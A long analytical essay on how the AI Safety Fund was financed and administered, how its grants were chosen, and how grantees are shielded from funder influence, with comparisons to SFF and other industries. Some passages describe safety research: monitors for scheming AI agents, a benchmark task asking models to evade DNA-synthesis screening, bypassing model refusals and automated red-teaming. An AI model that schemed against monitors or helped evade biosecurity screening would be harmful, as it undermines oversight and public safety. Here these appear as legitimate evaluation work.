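| Year to September 2024 | Investment income | $238,234 |
| Year to September 2024 | Expenses | $1,894,303 |
| End of September 2024 | Net assets | $11,206,337 |
| June and August 2025 | Transfers to the FMF | $7,554,260 |
| June and August 2025 | Transfers to EarthShare, an environmental charity | $202,813 |
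| August 2025 | Transfer to the Meridian Institute | $413,674 |
| After September 2024 | Remainder, not itemised | $3,035,590 |

The last line is the difference between the net assets and the listed transfers. It is large, but the reason may simply be when the grants were recorded. The Frontier Model Forum says the AISF awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. Meridian Prime announced that round in April but reported no grants for the year to September 2024. It may have recorded some payments to researchers under other expenses, but its total expenses were less than half of $4 million. It must therefore have recorded much of the first round later, if it recorded it at all.

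Meridian Prime's final return should have recorded those payments, but it lists both income and expenses as zero. Those figures can't be literally true, because the organisation was inviting proposals in December 2024. Meridian Prime said in the return that it had lost finance staff and access to its financial management system. Some or all of the missing $3.0 million probably went to first-round grantees and running costs.

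The same figures allow a rough guess at what Meridian's administration cost. If Meridian Prime received all $12 million, paid the whole first round and passed $7.55 million to the FMF, about $450,000 was left for everything else, or just under 4% of the fund. Meridian Prime's own books show $13.1 million of income. Subtracting the first round and the transfers to the FMF and EarthShare leaves about $1.3 million, or 11% of the fund, but this includes the cost of serving other clients. Both figures are uncertain, and both are too low if Meridian left some first-round payments for the FMF to make.

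The FMF received $7.55 million and in November 2025 awarded a little more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. That would leave about $2.3 million, before deducting the FMF's own costs and any first-round payments still due. The FMF plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research.

In the annual report, the FMF's executive director wrote that it had "allocated more than $10m" through its partnership with the AISF, but the two rounds total about $9.2 million. The remaining $800,000 or so may have gone to projects outside those rounds, or to administration. More likely, the director meant the size of the whole fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also gives as "over $10 million". The $7 million arrived before the FMF's financial year ended in June 2025, so its tax return for that year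 should show how it classified the money.

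## What the administrator decides

The AI Safety Fund's backers agreed on a purpose and a sum of money. To turn these into grants, someone had to pick topics, write eligibility rules, find reviewers, choose winners and check their results. Meridian handled this work until 2025, but the fund's documents do not always make clear who made the decisions.

### Topics

The Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 notice about the AISF listed three areas for later open calls: identifying safety-critical risks, assessing strategies for dealing with them, and putting mitigations in place. It also included an online form for researchers' comments on the agenda. The third area went beyond the funders' original focus, which was testing through evaluations and red teaming.

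Meridian Prime then issued three calls for proposals, on biosecurity and cybersecurity in November 2024 and on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in December. Much of the work it requested was testing. It asked biosecurity applicants to test whether a model could help someone hide a weapons project from the outside laboratories they hire. It asked cybersecurity applicants for "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model's help with people who don't. It also asked biosecurity applicants for ways to delete dangerous knowledge from a model and for safeguards that still work after users modify a downloaded model. The call on agents included cryptographic identities for AI agents and tests of watermarks on AI-generated media.

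Watermarks have little to do with dangerous capabilities, the subject the funders had stressed. Meridian or its advisers evidently had, and used, some discretion in interpreting the funders' purpose. They also gave applicants some choice of topics by describing those in each call as examples.

The companies could still influence what researchers proposed. The biosecurity and agents calls came with reading lists that included work by Anthropic and OpenAI, and an applicant trying to guess what reviewers want would probably start there. This influence is mild and hard to avoid in a field where the companies publish much of the best-known research.

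### Who could apply, and for how much

Because Meridian invited the applicants in round one, the decision about who could apply was also most of the decision about who would win.

In round two anyone eligible could apply, but projects had to deal with frontier models and last no more than a year. The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls linked to the FMF's definition of "frontier", which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The companies' own industry body therefore supplied one of the main eligibility tests. The definition is reasonable, but the models it covers change over time, because a model stops qualifying once a better one has been widely available for a year.

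The cybersecurity and agents calls kept round one's rule that projects must study deployed models. The biosecurity call also allowed work on "biodesign tools", specialised software for designing proteins and other biological parts.

The one-year limit suits tests that will soon be out of date, but it rules out most doctoral projects and any study that follows the same users for several years.

Meridian Prime set the range for biosecurity and cybersecurity grants at $350,000 to $600,000. A lone researcher who needed $50,000 for computing was eligible in principle, but that amount was far below the range. Large grants suit administrators, but the range also had a scientific case, because a good uplift study has to pay many participants. The agents call had a cap of $500,000 and no stated minimum.

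### The reviewers and the advisory committee

All three calls used the same eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance to frontier models, plans for peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. For accessibility, reviewers looked for open-source results but would accept a good reason for restricting them. Applicants could make up for the lack of a track record with a promising, well-scoped project, and naming expert advisers helped.

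The calls gave no weights for the criteria, and the weights can decide who wins. Suppose one proposal scores 9 for impact and 3 for equity, another scores 6 for each, and they are level on everything else. With equal weights they tie. If impact counts double, the first wins by 21 to 18. Whoever sets the weights has a good deal of power, and applicants could not tell from the calls who that was.

The calls refer to "our grant evaluators" without naming them. The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls also have a page header left over from a May 2024 draft of the AISF's terms of reference for what appears to be a technical review. So Meridian was probably writing rules for a group of technical reviewers six months before it asked for proposals.

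That group may or may not have been the advisory committee the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had promised. In October 2023 the FMF said only that the committee would "support" Meridian's work. In April 2024 it gave the committee one definite task, advising on further ways to share the research. Neither notice mentions a vote or a veto. The round-two calls and the FMF's announcement of the winners do not mention the committee. Meridian and the FMF do not seem to have publicised a list of its members.

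This gap matters because the committee was to include people from AI companies. If they scored proposals, the funders helped choose individual grantees. If they only helped publicise finished work, they had very little power, and Meridian's lack of AI expertise becomes a bigger worry. The public documents are consistent with both possibilities.

### Twenty-three grants

| | Round one | Round two |
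|---|---|---|
| Route in | Invitation | Three open calls |
| Proposals | Not published | More than 100 |
| Grants | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |
| Success rate | Unknown | Below 11% |

The average grant rose by about 42% between the rounds. Meridian did not publish the number of researchers it approached in round one, but a success rate for that round would mean little anyway, because Meridian approached people it already wanted to fund.

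If the average applicant in round two asked for as much as the average winner received, the proposals totaled at least $47 million, about four times the size of the whole fund. With that much choice, reviewers can fill a round with good projects and still shape the field according to their taste.

The winning projects' titles give some idea of that taste. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received money for monitors that catch scheming agents. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum listed synthetic content among the subjects of the calls, but none of the 11 titles mentions it. Meridian initially aimed for eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity combined, and judging by the titles, at most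 eight of the winners fit those subjects.

At least two of the 11, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had already done work for the AISF. This is unsurprising, since both had delivered a usable test, which is good evidence that a team can finish another project. But the invitations in round one may have helped determine who was competitive in round two.

It is also unclear who made the final choice. Proposals went to Meridian Prime in January 2025, and the FMF made the awards in November, after it had taken over the fund. Meridian's evaluators may have finished their ranking before the handover and left the FMF to sign the agreements, or the FMF may have reviewed all the proposals again.

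No grant could go out without the consent of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Researchers had applied to a fund that described itself as independent of its funders, but they got their answers from the FMF, which has four of those funders on its board, according to its annual report.

### Terms and results

Before applying, applicants had to confirm that they could sign the fund's standard grant agreement. This saved the administrator from negotiating with each winner's lawyers and meant Meridian set most of the terms alone. Applicants also had to be eligible under the fund's conflict-of-interest policy.

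Meridian Prime offered to show strong applications to other philanthropists if the applicants agreed. For the 90 or so teams that lost, this might have been more useful than feedback. The offer also gave Meridian some influence over money outside the pool, since it would decide which applications were strong enough to pass on.

The proposals had to include milestones, a plan for getting comments from other researchers and a procedure for handling security-sensitive findings. Each grantee therefore proposed how its own progress would be measured, and the administrator accepted this by making the grant. It is less clear who would decide whether to publish a dangerous result if a grantee and the administrator disagreed. Nemesys's biological test prompts had to be reviewed for such dangers before release, but the FMF did not name the reviewers.

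The FMF was more specific about a study it funded outside the AISF with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. In the study, beginners attempt a laboratory procedure, some with an AI model's help and some with only the internet. According to *Latest from the FMF*, an independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the results first, and its review would determine whether and when they were published.

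### What stayed with the funders

The funders chose the subject and the total funding at the start, and at the end they could decide whether to pay again.

Renewal is probably the stronger of these powers, because a funder can use it without giving any instructions. The 2023 announcement called the money "initial funding", which suggested that more might follow. More than two years later, the Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund still lists the total as "$10 million+" and describes plans for the remaining money, but doesn't mention new contributions. The funders have apparently added little or nothing to the pool. They may have disliked the results, lost interest when Meridian closed, or never intended to contribute again.

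The FMF now decides what the remaining money is for, and it plans to fund only narrow projects, which is a more limited purpose than the one announced in 2023. Before the takeover, a change like this would have needed at least an outside administrator's cooperation.

### Committees and individual regrantors

Donors to a regranting body give up more than the AISF's funders did, since they usually choose only the body and its general cause.

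Traditionally, a committee chooses which applications to fund. At the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds has since replaced, fund managers scored applications and voted on them.

Voting protects donors from one manager's bad judgement, but it tends to favour projects that nobody objects to. In an invented example, five managers score projects from −5 to +5 and fund any project that averages at least 2. A project that gets a 2 from every manager is funded, while one that gets the maximum 5 from two managers, 0 from two others and −1 from the fifth averages 1.8 and is turned down.

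An alternative is to give each manager a separate budget. Manifund, a charity that runs a website for funding projects, does this with people it calls regrantors. A regrantor who likes a project can fund it without persuading a committee. This is faster and makes unusual grants easier, but nobody else has to check the decision for mistakes. Like any American charity, Manifund must still be able to refuse a grant.

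People who know a field well enough to do this job tend to have ties to the organisations that need the money. Ryan Kidd helps to run a large training programme for AI safety researchers. Kidd's personal website also lists a role as a Manifund regrantor, a board seat at the London Initiative for Safe AI and advisory positions with several other groups in the field. Those connections are much of what makes someone like Kidd useful as a regrantor, but they also mean that a regranting body needs rules about grants to friends and colleagues. An outsider like Meridian could mostly do without such rules.

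### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to combine individual judgement with a shared budget. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, one of the AISF's funders, and sometimes for other donors. It had organised about $152 million in gifts and grants by early 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its home page.

SFF's main method is the "S-process", short for "simulation process". Evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good the first dollar would do for each applicant, how quickly that value falls with further dollars, and the point at which more money would be useless. Each recommender thus supplies a function u(x) for each applicant, which gives the value of the next dollar when the applicant already has x dollars.

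The funder similarly states how valuable it is to let each recommender direct another dollar. A program then simulates the recommenders spending the money bit by bit. The recommenders meet to discuss their numbers and can change them until the end of the last meeting. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommenders in an earlier round chose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like.

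This simplified case has two invented recommenders, Ruth and Omar, and three applicants. Each number is the value a recommender puts on an applicant's first, second or third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 6, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 1 |
| Training course | 9, 7, 5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Policy institute | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 4 |

The funder has $600,000 and trusts them equally, so they take turns spending $100,000.

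1. Ruth gives to the course, worth 9.
2. Omar gives to the institute, worth 10.
3. Ruth gives to the course again, because its second $100,000 is worth 7 and the laboratory's first is worth 6.
4. Omar gives to the institute again, by 8 to 7.
5. Ruth turns to the laboratory, since a third $100,000 for the course is worth only 5.
6. Omar takes Ruth's gift into account. The laboratory's second $100,000 is worth 5 and the institute's third is worth 4, so the laboratory gets the money.

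Each applicant ends up with $200,000. But if the funder had only $400,000, the process would stop after the fourth step, and the laboratory would get nothing even though it is the only applicant that both recommenders rate highly. A committee that averaged the numbers would start with the laboratory, because its average is 6.5 and each of the others averages 5, and would give it $200,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process intentionally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to a summary of the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

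The funder can change the result without expressing any view about the applicants. If Omar gets three of the first four turns, the institute receives $200,000 and the other two receive $100,000 each. The laboratory gains because the funder trusts Omar more.

Recommenders can also gain by hiding what they think. Suppose Ruth pretends to see no value in the laboratory. At the fifth step Ruth's money goes to the course, and at the sixth Omar funds the laboratory, which is worth 7 to Omar because it has received no money yet. By Ruth's real numbers, this outcome is worth 27, compared with 26 if Ruth had been honest. Open discussion makes this riskier, because Omar may ask why Ruth has lost interest in the laboratory, but Ruth still has a reason to try it.

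### The S-process in practice

In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, with six in the main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), they recommended that Tallinn give $34.33 million, nearly three times the size of the AISF.

Nearly all of an applicant's recommended funding can come from one group of recommenders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, was recommended for $1,607,000, and all but $46,000 of that came from the freedom track. The main track might have recommended so little for MIRI because two of its six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. SecureBio was recommended for $754,000, all of it from the main track.

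SFF evidently saw some value in agreement, because it also added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages all the recommenders' numbers. In the invented example, it would start with the laboratory. It accounted for about a tenth of the money recommended in 2025, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, a research non-profit.

FAR.AI and SecureBio also won AISF grants that year. Two very different selection methods picked some of the same organisations, which is mildly reassuring about both methods but also suggests that a second fund adds less variety than one might hope.

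Budgets are looser at the Survival and Flourishing Fund than at the AISF. The freedom track had an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million, but its three members accounted for $13.99 million, about 41% of the total. The fairness track came in under its estimate. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 result show that at least eight of twelve rounds since 2019 exceeded the top of their published estimates. A single rich funder can respond to good applications by paying more, but a pool that eight funders have already filled can't grow unless somebody asks them for more.

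Outside donors also have a small influence on funding. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if others give to the same organisation. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted this condition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also publishes recommendations that Tallinn did not fund, as in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), in case other donors want to fund them.

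Before any of this, applicants have to get past "speculators", who have their own budgets for quick grants, according to a copy of an SFF page on Longterm Wiki. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses them. An application that wins a speculation grant is guaranteed a place in the main process. A recommender can add one that didn't, but this is rare, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. In practice, then, most applicants need one speculator's approval to be evaluated. Even after that, recommenders only have to skim each application.

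The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps this system in its 2026 rules and adds separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all the rounds. SFF does not recommend grants to individuals without a fiscal sponsor, whereas the AISF's calls were open to independent researchers. SFF grantees must by default release their intellectual property under open licences, while the AISF treated openness as one of eight criteria.

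### Who can overrule whom

| Body | Who chooses the selectors | Who selects grants | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISF under Meridian | Apparently Meridian | Unnamed evaluators, perhaps with the advisory committee | Meridian Prime |
| AISF under the FMF | The FMF | Not published | The FMF's board |
| Long-Term Future Fund, while it ran | EA Funds | A committee | The host charity |
| Manifund | Manifund, sometimes with its donors | A single regrantor | Manifund |
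| S-process | SFF with Tallinn | Recommenders, through the program | Tallinn |

Tallinn has more formal power in the S-process than any one funder had over Meridian. He helps choose the recommenders, decides how much to defer to each and, in the 2025 round, could adjust the final amounts. Recommendations can also lapse if a grant turns out to be too much trouble to arrange. The recommenders' influence lasts only as long as Tallinn finds their advice useful.

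That is a reasonable arrangement for someone who wants good advice about spending a personal fortune, but it would be a poor one for a company paying for tests of its own products, because the company could change the weights after seeing which recommender liked the harshest test. The S-process does leave a better record than the AISF. SFF names nine of the twelve people who evaluated applications in 2025 and publishes how much each track recommended for each organisation. A rejected AISF applicant could learn who won, but not who had judged the proposals.

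## How an administrator shields grantees from funders

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all paid into the AI Safety Fund, so applicants in late 2024 had reason to wonder what would happen if their research made one of those companies look bad. In two of the fund's calls for proposals, *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) and *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), Meridian described the fund as "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of the funders would not rule out an award. The AI Safety Fund (2024) made the same promise in its cybersecurity call.

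The part about critics concerns the choice of grantees, but a funder can also influence research in other ways.

| Channel | What a funder could do | What an administrator can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Keep critics and harsh testers off the list of winners | Choose without the funders, and stop their staff from scoring tests of their own models |
| Contract terms | Ask for a right to approve or delay papers | Sign with the grantee itself and leave such rights out |
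| Conduct of the work | Press for an easier test or a kinder comparison | Handle the funders' comments itself, and make the team fix its methods in advance |
| Publication | Ask the team to drop or postpone a finding | Guarantee the right to publish, and send dangerous material to outside reviewers |
| Renewal | Stop paying for teams whose results it dislikes | Decide on second grants itself, for as long as the pool lasts |
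| Access to models | Refuse, limit or withdraw access | Very little, unless the companies promise access when they join the fund |

An administrator has most power over selection and contracts, which it handles itself. It has least over access, because the companies own the models.

### What the fund put in writing

The promise about critics is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer could keep it and still score a critic's proposal lower. It also concerns opinions, and a company has more to fear from a good test, even one run by a tactful team, than from a loud critic whose test is bad. Still, Meridian had some reason to keep the promise, since a critic who lost out could have cited it against Meridian.

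The fund's conflict-of-interest policy and standard grant agreement presumably specified whether an OpenAI employee on the advisory committee could score a test of OpenAI's models, and whether a funder could read a paper before it was published. Meridian posted both documents on the fund's website, but the links in the calls no longer seem to work. The calls mention the conflict-of-interest policy only as a condition for applicants, so it may not have applied to reviewers.

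Even an ordinary grant agreement gives grantees some protection when a neutral body signs it. Suppose a company hears that a grantee has found a way around its model's safeguards and asks to see the draft. The company has no contract with the grantee, so it has no contractual right to the draft. The grantee can refer the request to the administrator, which is easier than refusing a company that might later offer them a job. But a contract can't prevent informal requests, such as a friendly call from a former colleague who now works at the company.

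How well an administrator protects grantees depends on who it is. Grant agreements commonly let the grantmaker ask for progress reports and approve changes to the plan. Those rights would have been fairly harmless if Meridian held them. But the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) made the second-round awards, and if it kept similar terms, an association whose board the companies appoint now holds those rights.

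The fund also promised, in the April 2024 notice on the Frontier Model Forum's site, to publish its research results on its own website. That public promise makes a missing result easier to spot. Second-round projects could last a year at most, so any that began with the awards in November 2025 should be ending around now. Anyone can compare the Forum's list of 11 titles with what the teams publish.

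### Who controls the models

The AISF's rule that projects must study deployed models partly protects researchers, because they can buy access like any other customer and need no special permission. But the company still writes the terms of use, decides which requests the model refuses, and can close an account or change the model halfway through a study.

A test can be left without a result when an AI model refuses to do the task. SecureBio, which also built the Virology Capabilities Test with AISF money, created *ABC-Bench* (2026) to measure how well AI agents carry out biological tasks. One task was to alter DNA sequences to get them past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78% on it, compared with 22% for human experts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have no score because they refused every attempt.

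The refusals are good for safety, since the public should not get this kind of help. But they don't show what those models could do for someone who bypassed the refusals. An outside team can try to bypass them, but only the company can switch them off.

The rule also delays findings. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced the Virology Capabilities Test in a post titled *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. They pointed out that public models had overtaken experts many months before the test could confirm it, and argued on that basis for stricter checks before release. The AISF's rules excluded most pre-release research of this kind.

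An administrator could avoid part of this problem by asking each company, when it joins the fund, to promise any grantee access to a version of its model with fewer refusals. The access would come on standard terms, and the company would not see the proposal. Companies would then agree once, before they knew who would test their models or how. The biosecurity and agents calls did not offer applicants such access.

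### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known piece of AISF-funded research, and one of the funders might have disliked its findings. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in direct comparisons. The paper concluded that the next generation of models needed strong safeguards, and that only researchers at institutions with proper biosafety standards should get models without them.

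The paper came out in April 2025, while Meridian still ran the fund. So OpenAI's funding did not prevent publication of evidence that an OpenAI product could help with dangerous work.

It was probably a fairly easy case, though, because a high score on a hard science test is also good publicity for an AI company. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), all the leading AI companies have cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their own models. The Frontier Model Forum presents the virology test as one of its achievements. A harder case would be evidence that a company's safeguards don't work when the company has told the public that they do. Some second-round projects could produce such evidence, including Faculty AI's work on automated red-teaming for biosecurity.

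SecureBio's finding did not prevent it from getting more funding. It won a second-round AISF grant, and Mueller and Donoughe mention several grants from the FMF in 2025, including money for research on AI agents and for follow-up to earlier pilots. That is mildly reassuring about renewal, but it also gives SecureBio a continuing relationship to protect, and the FMF now decides on the next AISF grant.

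SecureBio has ties to the industry beyond the grants. It licenses its tests to several leading AI companies, assesses models for them before release, and has supplied data that they used to filter dangerous biology out of training material. A company that disliked a SecureBio paper could let a licence lapse while keeping the grant in place, and no grant administrator could prevent this. SecureBio's best protection is probably its varied income, which also includes a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and government work in the United States and Europe.

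### A laboratory study without a neutral administrator

The laboratory study of beginners that the FMF and Sentinel Bio funded outside the AISF cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one of its staff was a senior author of the study. The cost was more than three times the largest grant the AISF's calls allowed and almost five times METR's estimate for the virology test.

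Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three core tasks modelled the making of a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. About half the participants had only the internet. The rest could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The AI group did a little better on four of the five individual tasks. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is better evidence against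 a very large effect than against a modest one.

The team had no neutral administrator between it and the FMF, so it used other protections. The researchers registered their main outcome before the participants started work. An independent statistician assigned people to the two groups using a public source of random numbers, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The team also registered its analysis plan before learning who had used AI.

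These protections mattered after the study ended, when the team lowered the amount of virus that counted as success from 100 billion to 20 billion genome copies per millilitre. The researchers made the change before they knew which results belonged to which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one, as readers might otherwise suspect.

The funders were still close to the work. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and they thank staff at all six of the FMF's member companies for help with design and operations. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, presumably with the companies' agreement. With the filters on, the study might have measured their effect rather than what a beginner could learn from the models. Active Site's closeness to the companies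 apparently gave it access that SecureBio lacked when models refused its DNA task.

The review before publication was less independent than the FMF had suggested. The FMF had promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would decide whether and when to release the results. The board did authorise publication, but the FMF and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists ten members, including Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director. Two of the ten seats did not give the two organisations control, and Meserole may well have been useful on the board. But the FMF helped fund the study, and the companies whose models were being tested fund the FMF.

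The result suited the companies, so the board never had to face the hard decision. METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. If AI had made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the finding would have been much more dangerous to publish and much more embarrassing, and the same ten people would have had to separate the danger from the embarrassment.

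METR would like to see trials like this about every six months and suggests that AI companies could pool money for them. A neutral administrator would be well suited to running such a pool if it could get the same access to the models.

### Dangerous findings and embarrassing ones

Some review before release is reasonable in this field, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a virus could help others do the same. But a dangerous finding can also be embarrassing, and a reviewer who wants to suppress it for that reason can cite the danger instead.

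Researchers can often withhold the dangerous part of their work and publish the rest. *ABC-Bench* left out the prompt for its DNA-screening task but gave the models' scores. SecureBio made the questions in the virology test available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, and published the headline results. This lets readers see how capable the models are without giving would-be attackers instructions.

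This works less well for what biosecurity researchers call an attention hazard, the risk that a finding gives somebody an idea even without instructions. *ABC-Bench* acknowledged this risk and concluded that publication was worth it. A more cautious reviewer could use the same concept to suppress any score that makes a model look dangerous, and those are the scores a company would most like to suppress.

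An administrator can make that harder by choosing reviewers with no ties to AI companies and asking them only whether release would help someone cause harm. It can also set a deadline for the review and require written reasons for anything the reviewers withhold. Suppressing a result entirely should require a much stronger reason than removing dangerous instructions from it.

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF's) own approach gives the companies a larger role. In March 2025 it published a scheme that sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: public, trusted experts only, and private. The FMF says the scheme reflects preliminary thinking across its member firms. These firms know a lot about the dangers, but they also have an interest in which results stay private. The FMF's directors include Anthropic's head of global affairs and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy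 and public affairs, whose work presumably involves protecting their companies' reputations.

Reviews can also take a long time. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in June 2025 that the hazard review of Nemesys Insights' bacterial test was pending, and its annual report that December described the review in the same words. Outsiders can't tell whether the review had taken at least six months or the FMF had copied an old paragraph.

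### How funded research reports its funding

Readers need to know who paid for a study before they can ask whether the money influenced it. The post that announced the virology test does not mention a funder. The FMF publicised its support two months after the paper came out, so someone who read only the post would not have learned that OpenAI had paid into the fund that supported a test of its own model.

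The *ABC-Bench* paper thanks Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "additional collaborator organizations". The FMF could be one of the unnamed organisations, since SecureBio had received FMF money for research on AI agents, but the paper doesn't show that it is. Readers would want to know whether the FMF funded the work because the paper compares models made by the FMF's members.

The laboratory study disclosed more. Hong and colleagues name the FMF, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation as funders, disclose the two funders' seats on the advisory board, and declare no competing interests. But readers still have to know, or find out, that the FMF gets its money from the companies whose models the study used.

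*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), by comparison, received travel grants and logistical help from Meta, a major developer of open models. The paper thanks Meta by name and says it had "no editorial input". That is clearer than thanking an intermediary, but the assurance covers only the writing, and the paper also credits Meta with organising the workshop where the project began.

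An intermediary can thus protect the researcher but make disclosure worse. "Supported by the AI Safety Fund" is accurate, but it doesn't name the four AI companies behind the fund, whose name sounds like a charity's. An administrator could easily add a standard paragraph to its grant agreement that names the funders, identifies any that made the models under test, and states whether they saw the results early.

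### Grantees with their own rules

Some researchers don't rely on the grantmaker to protect their independence. SecureBio has published principles that it follows in every model assessment, which build on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. Such rules are most useful where no AISF-style administrator oversees the work, as in SecureBio's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff can also cite them when a client asks for a favour, but SecureBio enforces them itself, against its own customers.

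Other groups refuse company money. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. A policy like this removes the temptation to please a company to win its next contract, but the evaluator still needs access to the company's models, and the company can withdraw free credits as easily as a grant.

Pooled funds are awkward for these groups because they can't accept one donor's money without the others'. Jaan Tallinn's contribution to the AISF, for example, went into the same pool as OpenAI's. A group that refuses all company money would have to turn down the philanthropists' share too. A group that refuses only direct payments from companies could take an AISF grant, but would care a great deal whether Meridian or the FMF administered it.

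Collaboration makes the separation between funders and grantees even less clear, because a rule about who pays an organisation doesn't cover which projects its staff may join. METR's Luca Righetti, for example, was a senior author of the laboratory study, which the FMF helped pay for. The paper discloses this, and there is nothing improper in it.

### When an administrator would resist

All these arrangements depend on an administrator that is willing to say no to a funder. A simple condition shows what that willingness might depend on. It is an illustration, and it ignores honesty, which is a large omission. Let F be the future business that the funder could offer or withhold, L the business that the administrator would lose if people learned that it had given in, and p the chance that they would learn. The administrator resists if

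p × L > F

Suppose a funder hints at a second $10 million fund, which would earn the administrator $800,000 at a hypothetical 8% fee. If being exposed for giving in to the funder would cost Meridian about $3.8 million, a tenth of what it took in during tax year 2023 ($38.1 million), it would resist whenever the chance of exposure was above 21%. If exposure would cost only $1 million, it would resist only if the chance was above 80%.

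Coalitions can raise p with little effort by naming the reviewers, keeping the conflict-of-interest policy online and recording every contact between a funder and the administrator about a grant. The AISF did not publicise its reviewers, and its conflict-of-interest policy no longer appears to be online. L was probably high for Meridian, which had dozens of other foundation funders and earned its income as a trusted third party in disputes. But an organisation that is running out of money, as Meridian was by 2025, may care more about next year's fees than about its reputation in five years. There is no sign that any funder pressured Meridian or that Meridian gave in to pressure.

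The condition works badly when nobody asks for anything. If an administrator guesses what a funder wants and quietly provides it, there is no request to expose, so p is close to zero. Grantees can do the same when they choose what to study.

The calculation is different for the FMF, which has a reason to refuse favours to any one company. If its six members paid equal shares of its $3 million operating revenue for the year to June 2025, each paid $500,000. A member that asked the FMF to suppress a bad result about its own model would be seeking an advantage over five competitors, who could leave if they found out.

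The FMF has much less reason to resist something that all six member companies want, such as keeping quiet about a weakness that their models share. It has no other customers who would punish it for complying. In 2025 the AI Safety Fund's home page, according to an unofficial copy, presented the FMF's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage of the change in management. That connection probably does help grantees get access to models, but a grantee with bad news about the whole industry would have been safer with Meridian.

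## What other fields show about whether the shield holds

There is no public record of a company trying to stop an AI Safety Fund grant or suppress a result. The fund's protections may have worked, or they may not have been tested yet. Other industries have paid for research on their own products for much longer. Research on air pollution, tobacco smoke, brain injuries in American football and Facebook's effect on elections gave some company or league a reason to interfere, and what happened in each case is documented.

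### Car makers and their regulator

In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got on badly. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, described the studies of that time as "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit that funds air pollution research for both of them.

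HEI's sponsors have a say in who sits on its board, which the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must both accept. They also help set priorities for its five-year research plans, but according to Greenbaum, HEI's former president, they have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies. The board appoints a Research Committee, which selects studies by competition, and a separate Review Committee, which critiques the finished reports. HEI publishes every result. It takes no positions on policy because its board worries that later findings would look like support for a position it had already taken.

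HEI's hardest test began in 1997. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults also found higher death rates in more polluted cities. When the EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles, critics in industry and Congress demanded the original data. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later made the same request.

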